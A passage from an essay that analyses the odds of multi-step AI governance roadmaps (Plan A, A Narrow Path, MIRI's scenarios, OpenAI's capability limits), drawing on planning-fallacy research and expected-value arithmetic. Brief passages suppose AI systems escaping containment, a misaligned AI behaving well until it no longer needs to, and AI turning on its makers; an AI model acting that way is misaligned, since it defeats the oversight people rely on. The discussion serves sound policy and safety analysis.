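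Noise also can't explain Bar-Hillel's bets. It pulls a 48 percent chance towards 50 but never past it, so it wouldn't make people prefer seven marbles in a row to an even chance. Anchoring explains the bets better. For most AI roadmaps, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because both imply that people will overrate a plan whose true chance is low. They predict different errors for a plan with, say, an 80 percent chance, which people would overrate if they anchor on the chances of its individual steps and underrate if noise is the cause.

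### Projects that run late

People also misjudge plans they know well. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in.

| Forecast or result | Average days from the call |
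|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 |
| Actual | 55.5 |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so they understate the delays. Only 30 percent of the students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and actual times, so the forecasts were much better for ranking the theses than for predicting when they would be finished.

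In a later study in the same paper, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the work took up 71 percent of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3 percent, and past problems 1 percent, although they had plenty of past problems to draw on. When Buehler and colleagues asked about an earlier missed date, the students tended to blame something temporary and specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. This way of explaining failures means that people can remember them all and still treat each one as an exception.

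Experts also underestimate how long complex work takes. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of long financial tasks for testing AI systems, a finance professional initially estimated that the tasks would take a person 12.5 hours on average, but they took analysts over 18. Part of the gap came from detailed marking rules the analysts had to follow, a kind of overhead that plans tend to leave out.

These results matter whenever a step has to finish in time, though they don't translate directly into a chance of success, because a late step can still succeed. In step 4 of the five-step example, suppose the agreement gains ten years and the alignment researchers expect to need seven. If they overran by the same proportion as the thesis students, they would need about eleven and a half years and finish too late, despite the three-year margin.

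Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a textbook for a course on decision making in Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, everyone wrote down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. His own estimate, a few minutes earlier, had been as hopeful as everyone else's.

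The team carried on and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest. Nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) uses the term "inside view" for the first way of forecasting, which starts from the plan itself and what might happen to it. A forecaster taking the outside view treats the plan as one of a class and looks at how the others turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers a fluke and says they shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. The story does show that an expert can know the record of similar projects and not connect it with the one at hand.

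Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting records of large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 of them, including dams, railways and computer systems. About 48 percent kept to their budget, 8.5 percent kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent did both and also delivered the promised benefits. Each extra requirement rules out most of the projects that met the earlier ones.

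These figures reflect both honest mistakes and salesmanship. Buehler and colleagues point out that supporters of a public project may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win approval. People who write AI roadmaps also want approval, but not all of them oversell. Plan A, for example, describes itself as unlikely to happen.

### A chain with measured steps

Drug development is a chain of steps, and the success rate of each step has been measured. A new drug goes through a first phase of trials, mainly for safety, then a second to see whether it seems to work, then a third with many more patients, and finally a regulator's review. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two partners published success rates for 2011 to 2020.

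| Step | Chance, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Of 1,000 drugs, still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 87 |
| Approval | 90.6% | 79 |

About 8 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. The success rate for each phase counts only the drugs that reached it, so the phase 3 rate comes only from drugs that passed phase 2. A company can see from the table that a drug that has passed phase 2 has a 52 percent chance of approval.

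Estimates of a chain's overall success rate can differ even when they are based on measured outcomes. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) followed individual drugs through trials in an earlier period and put the overall rate at 13.8 percent. The trade group's figures range from 3.6 percent for urology to 23.9 percent for blood disorders. A forecaster who applied the overall average to a blood drug would be far too pessimistic, so the choice of past cases matters a great deal.

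### Do the remedies work?

The best direct test of using past cases is another experiment by Buehler and colleagues. They gave 123 students a short computer assignment and asked when they would finish it. One group only made a forecast. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also did this, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described how the assignment might take that long.

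| Group | Average days later than forecast | Finished by the forecast time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 1.3 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past cases | 1.0 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled and connected them | 0.1 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did very little unless people connected it to the new task. Making that connection removed the optimism, but the errors were as large as before because forecasts were now too late about as often as they were too early. The correlation between forecasts and results didn't improve significantly either. If this carries over to AI plans, a government can use past cases to estimate roughly how much to discount all of its plans, but they won't help much in choosing the best one.

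On a larger scale, forecasters use written records. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes collecting similar projects, finding the spread of their results, and placing the new project within it. Flyvbjerg's simpler version compares the predicted and actual costs of many projects and corrects the new estimate by the usual gap. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed the approach in 2005, and its first use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. The city's trams opened in 2014, years late and far over budget. A better forecast evidently doesn't speed up construction, and one project isn't enough to judge whether the method forecasts well.

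The records have to be actual logs rather than memories. In *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, programming students looking back on assignments overstated how long they had spent in 79 percent of cases, usually by 45 percent or more. Forecasts usually understate how long work will take, so a planner who adjusted them using remembered times could correct too far.

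Another common suggestion is to ask outsiders, because they aren't attached to the plan. In Buehler and colleagues' last study, observers used past experience more than the people doing the work did, but they were too pessimistic. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, by contrast, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. So there is no fixed correction to apply to an outsider's estimate.

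Experiments also support breaking a task into parts, at least for estimating time. Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people gave longer and less optimistic estimates after listing what a task involved. Forsyth and Burt (2008) found in three experiments that people allowed more total time when they estimated the parts of a job separately than when they estimated the job as a whole. But splitting a plan into parts is also what leads to the multiple-stage fallacy. It makes people more cautious, which is an improvement only if they were too optimistic to begin with.

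The same goes for the premortem, a method popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team supposes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an outcome this way makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But those researchers looked at what kinds of explanation people produced, and didn't check whether the explanations came true. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons. We don't yet know whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Still, a premortem takes little effort, and it makes people spend time on obstacles, which had taken up 3 percent of the students' thoughts.

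Forecasters can combine these methods. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for training AI forecasters, instructs them to find the usual outcome for similar cases first, then split the question into the few parts that matter most. That order makes sense for people too, because the first number they consider is likely to anchor their later estimates, and past results are a better anchor than a plan.

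### Are any past cases similar enough to AI roadmaps?

Yudkowsky firmly supports the outside view. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. But this advice applies only when a project is broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. A whole roadmap has no such class, because no two rival powers have ever agreed to hold back a general-purpose technology while scientists worked out how to control it.

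Arms control is the obvious precedent for individual steps, such as agreement and verification in the five-step example, and its record is mixed. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, was never adopted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

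This is hard to turn into a percentage. Many proposals failed before anyone wrote them down, so a list of famous treaties makes success look too common. The count should also leave out proposals that one side never wanted, because the 0.6 for step 2 assumes that both governments already want a slowdown. Those proposals are failures of step 1. Only a handful of cases may be left, and a different but equally reasonable choice of cases could easily move the figure from 0.6 to 0.3, which alone would halve the chance of the whole plan.

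Research programmes offer some guidance for alignment, mainly that they take longer than the researchers expect. They are less useful for judging whether a solution exists. For the last step, the nearest reference class is the AI models that developers have already released, none of which has taken control from humanity. That record doesn't justify a success rate of 100 percent, because those models were all within the old limits and the last step concerns systems beyond them. Forecasters are better off admitting that their probability for this step is a judgement and giving it a wide range.

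### How can both errors be true?

The experiments suggest that people overrate plans with many steps. Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of each step gives answers that are too low. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged a whole sequence at once, while Silver estimated a probability for each stage of Trump's campaign and multiplied them.

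Costello and Watts's formula shows how one person could make both mistakes. If the numbers in the five-step example are the true probabilities and the noise levels are those from the coloured shapes, the person's estimates for the five steps shrink slightly, to 0.50, 0.59, 0.68, 0.59 and 0.77. Multiplying these gives 9 percent, just below the true figure of 10 percent, but the same person judging the plan as a whole would say 17 percent.

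The gap grows with the number of steps. If ten steps each have a true chance of 0.9, the chance that all of them succeed is 35 percent. Judging the steps one at a time gives 22 percent, while judging the plan as a whole gives 38 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since estimating the odds of a treaty is surely noisier than counting red squares, and a sequence of ten events may be much harder to judge than a pair.

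Who is judging also matters. The thesis students were forecasting their own work and were too hopeful, while Silver was forecasting somebody else's campaign. A plan's supporters will tend to look at it as a whole, from the inside, and its critics will tend to list the steps, so their estimates could differ widely even if they agreed about every fact.

When each step is more likely than not to succeed but the whole plan isn't, the true probability of success probably lies between the direct estimate for the whole plan and the product of the step estimates, so making both gives a rough upper and lower limit. This doesn't work when the steps are themselves unlikely. Five steps with a true chance of 0.3 each will all succeed about 0.24 percent of the time. If noise raises each step estimate to 0.32, their product is 0.34 percent, so both estimates are too high.

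## What has to go right in the published AI roadmaps?

Plan A gives its steps year by year, so it is easier to examine than most roadmaps. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the writers had American leaders make only good decisions and everyone else behave realistically, which includes trying to thwart the United States whenever that would benefit them. Plan A therefore argues at length that China might accept a deal but assumes that the United States would offer one, so estimating the probability of that offer requires other evidence.

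### Plan A from 2028 to 2040

The story starts with the 2028 presidential election. AI has become a leading issue, and both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". A reader who quoted this line under the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that if voters dislike AI companies and the candidates are competing to sound tough, the simplest promise is that the government will take the companies over. The reader thought the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, would supply the legal authority. The plan depends on public alarm about AI leading to a joint slowdown with China. The same alarm could lead to a nationalised American project instead, so it is weaker evidence for this step than it seems.

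In 2029 the new president proposes joint regulation to China, because advisers insist that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he expects something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than just a signed treaty. The Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time, so the comparison shows that governments can work closely together without trusting each other. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union, whereas leaders in 2029 would have to make a similar effort to prevent harm that might not have happened yet.

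The two governments then have to account for the chips. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the rest. The team expects governments to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Kokotajlo also gives a figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. The team is less sure what a government could do with the chips that nobody finds. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

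Next, the chips go to licensed data centres. Each country's auditors can inspect the other country's centres, and both governments can use monitoring devices to see what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the devices in the single-digit billions of dollars, and says they would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready, which is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues' assessment.

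From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Somebody has to decide whether a new technique would push systems past the ceiling, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, and its regulator approves. Academics notice that the model seems smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique, and months pass before the president can deal with it.

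The reader concluded that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The story is invented, and the reader admitted that good AI assistants might help the regulators a lot. But it points to an easily missed precondition, which is that regulators must recognise a dangerous technique about as fast as companies can copy it.

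In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling once it allows AI systems that match the best human experts. Systems at this level must be good enough to do alignment research, but weak enough that guards, monitoring and restricted connections can contain them if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. If an AI that can solve alignment can also escape, the step fails however well the governments behave.

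The alignment research starts with AI systems that people don't fully trust. Researchers first have to get enough useful work out of them to build more trustworthy systems, which then take over most of the research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, which amounts to 100 billion years of human thinking every calendar year. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough.

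The figure of a billion researchers makes the task look easier than it is. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps redo training runs with a different design, which takes time however many researchers there are. The worst failures may also stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation could behave well until it no longer needs to. If the researchers are themselves AIs that might be misaligned, having a billion of them helps little.

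Around 2040, once everyone is very confident the AI systems are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an unjustified order to launch them. The handover is meant to remove the dangers of people breaking the deal or starting a war. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story and the world could wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

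A short list of these steps leaves out some demanding requirements. Between a deal in 2029 and a handover in 2040, Americans will elect a president twice, in 2032 and 2036, and Xi Jinping, now 73, will turn 87. New leaders would have to keep a bargain they didn't make, while only 8 percent of Americans had paid work and most lived on a government dividend.

The two economies would also have to grow at similar rates. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25 percent a year, or about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore limits growth too, with monitored economic zones and a cap of one doubling a year. These limits need further agreements and more inspectors.

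The five steps of the invented example roughly match this sequence: (1) the election, (2) the deal, (3) the chips and data centres, (4) holding the ceiling long enough for the research to succeed, and (5) the handover and what follows. The probability for the fourth step therefore has to cover a decade of regulation as well as a scientific breakthrough.

### Why the plan has a time limit

Plan A does not require governments to finish by 2040. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. The plan still aims to finish within a decade or two, because the conditions that make a pause possible get worse with time.

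One reason is that agreements break down. Alexander's examples are the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The authors' 48 percent estimate for collapse or serious impairment within ten years gives a rough formula. If the danger is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and the chance that the deal is still sound after t years is

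0.52^(t/10)

This gives 72 percent after five years, 52 percent after ten and 27 percent after twenty. In practice, the danger would probably be greatest when a new leader took office, but the formula shows why a research programme that needs twenty years is much riskier than one that needs ten, even if both are certain to succeed eventually.

Another reason is that a hidden project might catch up. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The whole world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of that does AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research. Work that takes them a month would take the hidden project about 17 years, or about two years if its methods became eight times as efficient. Alexander reports that, by the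 authors' calculations, a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Readers disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that two governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to cheat, and that chips mostly wear out after about five years. Another replied that each country could gain power by building something slightly beyond the agreed limit, however low the limit was. Both could be right, since fear affects where governments set the limit but doesn't remove the temptation to exceed it.

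Finally, if better chips and methods eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, counting chips in large data centres will no longer be enough. Alexander thinks that stopping such training completely could take authoritarian-looking measures or a general economic slowdown. A long pause also leaves the world exposed to dangers that aligned AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though Alexander thinks these dangers alone would justify a slightly longer delay than the other reasons do.

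The chance that verification works depends on how long a deal has been running. It might be 0.9 in the second year and 0.4 in the twentieth, so an estimator should use the figure for the years in which the research depends on verification.

### A Narrow Path and its authors' progress since 2024

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the view behind Plan A is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The non-profit ControlAI had already proposed a longer delay in its October 2024 roadmap, *A Narrow Path*, which has three phases. In the first, Safety, national governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, a treaty and new international institutions keep these restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between countries. In the third, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure intelligence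 and to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

The first phase rests on four safety conditions. Developers must not use AI systems to improve AI systems, or build systems that can break out of their environment, "unbounded" systems whose abilities they can't reliably limit in advance, or systems with superhuman general intelligence. The first condition has become harder to meet since 2024 because AI systems now do some of the research at the companies that build them. Governments would therefore have to stop an existing practice instead of mainly preventing a future one.

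Since publishing the roadmap, ControlAI has mostly worked on building political will. Its *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, and two debates in the House of Lords. Its work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026).

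This is real evidence that politicians will listen, and better than a scenario can provide. It is still a long way from the first phase, which needs laws in the countries where companies are building the most advanced AI. ControlAI plans to establish a presence in every G7 country, but China isn't one of them, and the second phase could hardly work without China.

### Four scenarios with different preconditions

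In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, each with its own conditions for ending well.

"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" favours a scenario called Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development and later agree to stop. They would need to know where the AI chips are, and enough of them would have to take part that no country outside the agreement could continue. Countries wouldn't all need to believe today that a halt is necessary, because the means of stopping AI would also be useful against criminals and terrorists who misuse it.

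In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. This scenario needs no treaty, but to succeed, the government would have to stay ahead of its rivals, keep them from stealing the technology, avoid a war with them, keep its AI under control and then use its power responsibly. If each of these five conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three.

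A Light-Touch world resembles 2025, with companies developing AI under little regulation. Hopes for it usually depend on defensive technology keeping up with new means of attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that such a world would last, partly because governments are likely to step in once AI matters enough to their armies. In the last scenario, Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects. This remains stable only if each country can see what the others are building and can damage it.

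### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much shorter chain of preconditions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI developers would agree on a series of limits and move past each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer could pass the first limit only if people could still monitor what its models do.

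Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested a common measure a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually comes next, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks modern AI's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a vast amount of text. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help its competitors.

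Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

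Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how large this gap might be. It compares the scores of models that anyone can download on an index that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a year's progress would take a little under two years under a cap. The statistical range is 35 to 75 percent, or between nearly three years and 16 months. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, and it could well understate progress under a cap, because companies that couldn't improve the first stage would put more effort into the others.

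Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which is some evidence that a company will stop when it is worried. But OpenAI also argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. The proposal has fewer steps on paper than Plan A mainly because it leaves out necessary ones, such as inspections and penalties.

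### The steps that recur

The table combines the steps of the roadmaps that rely on restraint. It omits the US National Project and the Light-Touch world because most of their preconditions are different.

| Step | Roadmaps that include it | Who must act | Evidence that it can be done | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI an urgent political issue | Plan A, A Narrow Path, Off Switch and Halt | Voters, lawmakers and national leaders | Hundreds of lawmakers have accepted briefings | Alarm that favours restraint over a national race |
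| Reach an agreement | All four, though OpenAI's is between companies | The US and China, or the leading developers | Rivals have signed nuclear treaties, and developers have begun sharing data | Terms that every important party accepts |
| Account for chips and monitor their use | Plan A, A Narrow Path, Off Switch and Halt | Chipmakers, data centre owners and inspectors | Few companies make the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide | Access for inspectors, and devices that cheats can't defeat |
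| Set a capability limit and enforce it | All four, as a ceiling, a ban or a halt | Regulators or developers | OpenAI has paused its own training | A good measure, and a way to settle disputes |
| Learn to build more capable AI safely | All four | Researchers, with AI systems in Plan A | Present methods partly work on present systems | Time, and tests that expose hidden failures |
| Go beyond the limit | Plan A, A Narrow Path, OpenAI's proposal | Governments and developers | None yet for superintelligence | Strong evidence that the research has succeeded |

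The step in the chips row has the firmest support because it concerns physical objects that few companies make. The steps in the last two rows have the weakest support. Even a perfect treaty would leave those two steps almost as uncertain as they are now, though much of the debate about roadmaps is about treaties.

Similar steps can also require opposite things. Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research, while *A Narrow Path* begins by forbidding the use of AI to improve AI, and any exception for safety research would need careful wording. The endings differ even more. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, while Plan A ends with AI systems controlling nuclear weapons. A possible reply is that people would still control policy, and that aligned AI would protect this control from a coup. Still,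 a politician who supports limits on AI to keep people in charge may not support Plan A's last step.

### When fixing one step damages another

Plan A's research transparency lets outsiders check the work, helps other companies catch up and makes secret investment less rewarding. But readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that publication usually speeds research up. Google published the design behind today's language models, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. One reader reported that a member of the Plan A team had conceded on a podcast that transparency alone wouldn't slow research, so regulation has to be the main way of slowing it.

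Publication also helps hidden projects, which can use better methods without developing them. Plan A would therefore hold back new methods and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. But if the deal broke down, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. So Plan A would also require the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapsed, and each country would have to be able to destroy the other's. Each measure is sensible, but together these responses to a problem with research give governments a reason not to sign.

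An estimator therefore can't give transparency good odds while imagining these safeguards, and then give the agreement good odds while imagining a milder deal.

Friedman argues that the United States and China have conflicting demands. Both might fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the capability limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it gives China access to research, time for its companies to catch up and a position near the front. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way to contain China by technical means.

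Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beijing has a 90 percent chance of accepting a generous deal and Washington has a 20 percent chance, while for a deal that protects the American lead the chances are 20 and 80 percent. If the decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that both accept is 18 percent for the first deal and 16 percent for the second. It is 25 percent for a compromise that each has a 50 percent chance of accepting. But an advocate who assumes the generous deal when discussing Beijing and the protective one when discussing Washington will get 72 percent, by multiplying 90 percent by 80 percent. This mistake is probably common, because arguments about China and America tend to appear in separate chapters.

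Friedman's objection is strongest if leaders care mainly about relative power, but Kokotajlo gives a reason why they might not. Nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them, whereas Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. A president could also use superintelligence against domestic opponents, which nobody can do with a nuclear missile, so many Americans would have their own reasons to want a deal. If leaders come to believe this, they may accept terms they would now refuse. The agreement then depends on whether the first step made leaders afraid of AI or of China, because they will bargain much harder if they are afraid of China.

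### Would the deal work as a deal?

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn (2026) doubts that China would feel the need for an agreement. In the scenario, China falls behind in 2029 and signs to avoid a dangerous disadvantage. 1a3orn puts the present American lead in AI at about eight months and isn't sure that it will grow, that a larger lead would bring general dominance, or that Chinese leaders would foresee this. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and a confident country might not accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

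One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that if China catches up, the argument for China signing gets much weaker, but the United States then has more reason to want a deal. That is a fair answer, but it also confirms that the two governments' willingness to sign tends to move in opposite directions. Evidence that one has become more willing therefore shouldn't raise the estimated chance of an agreement by much.

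Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would also slow China because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. The United States could then act before finishing a negotiation. But if China would sign mainly because it fears falling further behind, it would have less reason to sign once America has already slowed down.

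1a3orn's main objection is that Plan A barely explains how the countries would settle disputes after the signing without destroying each other's computing power. It explains in detail how each could do that and how each would see what the other is doing. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they can't test a model in advance if it keeps changing. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

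1a3orn argues that an agreement is supposed to narrow what countries can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do, and that if every disagreement comes down to bargaining power, governments have little reason to expect wise decisions or to sign at all. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately kept the arrangement loose. The author welcomed better ideas, but said that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, in which neither government can see what the other's companies are doing.

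That reply defends the deal as better than nothing once it exists, but 1a3orn also asks whether it would ever exist. A leader who signs accepts a definite new danger, that a rival can wreck much of the economy, in return for protection against an uncertain one. Radar can detect missiles in flight, which gives nuclear deterrence a clear signal, but the signal for a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who often disagree. Beijing might also worry that an unstable American president would destroy its data centres for some unrelated reason, and Washington might worry that China would destroy American ones deliberately if China's economy depended less on AI than America's. Drafting a procedure for disputes could improve the plan's chances, though 1a3orn suspects that any procedure acceptable to one side would be unacceptable to the other.

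The monitoring could also reduce support at home. If the whole economy runs on AI, whoever can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything. Plan A guarantees that companies won't store users' conversations, but only for a limited amount of computing power. 1a3orn cites caps of 100,000 H100 equivalents with the full guarantee, 100 million with a partial one and 100 billion with none. If companies used all of this capacity, 99.9 percent would have no guarantee. 1a3orn adds that nothing would stop either government from dropping the guarantee later.

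The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The author also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use and without its ban on new advanced models that anyone can download. If so, negotiators could make the deal easier for voters to accept without giving up much safety. Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the privacy guarantee. The governments would make that choice themselves, and the version without the guarantee would give them more power.

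## What is a plan worth if it stops partway?

The five-step example succeeds completely about one time in ten. In the other nine the plan stops somewhere, and any estimate of what it is worth has to include those cases. The method is to multiply the chance of stopping at each point by the value of being there, then add up the results:

expected value = P₀ × V₀ + P₁ × V₁ + … + Pₙ × Vₙ

Pₖ is the probability that the plan completes exactly k steps, and Vₖ is the resulting world's score relative to the baseline. The plan's expected value is the average score over many imagined attempts.

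To complete exactly two steps, the example plan has to gain political will (0.5), reach an agreement (0.6) and then fail at verification (0.3), which gives a chance of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table lists the chance of stopping at each point and three invented sets of scores.

| Steps completed | Chance of stopping there | All-or-nothing | Useful stages | Harmful stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
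| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 15 | −20 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0 | 30 | −40 |
| 4 | 0.0252 | 0 | 45 | −60 |
| 5 | 0.1008 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected value** | | **10.1** | **16.1** | **3.4** |

A plan that stops partway can still be worth something if its completed stages leave behind something useful, such as officials who understand AI or inspectors who already have access to data centres. Other stages do harm if the plan stops there. For example, an agreement without verification holds back only the country that honours it. The later a plan fails, the more dangerous the technology is by then.

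The chance of complete success is the same in all three cases. Two people could agree on that chance, and on every conditional probability behind it, while one thought the plan was worth nearly five times as much as the other did. If the harmful stages were 50% worse, the plan would be worth roughly nothing.

Early stops deserve the most attention because they are the most likely. Adding ten points to the value of stopping after one step raises the expected value by 2, compared with 0.25 for stopping after four steps.

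When a plan has harmful stages, completing a step can make things worse, which never happens in an all-or-nothing plan. In the harmful case, the plan is worth 11.4 on the day the governments sign, given a 0.7 chance that verification works. If that chance were 0.4, the plan would be worth about −2, and signing would make things worse. The break-even chance is about 0.45.

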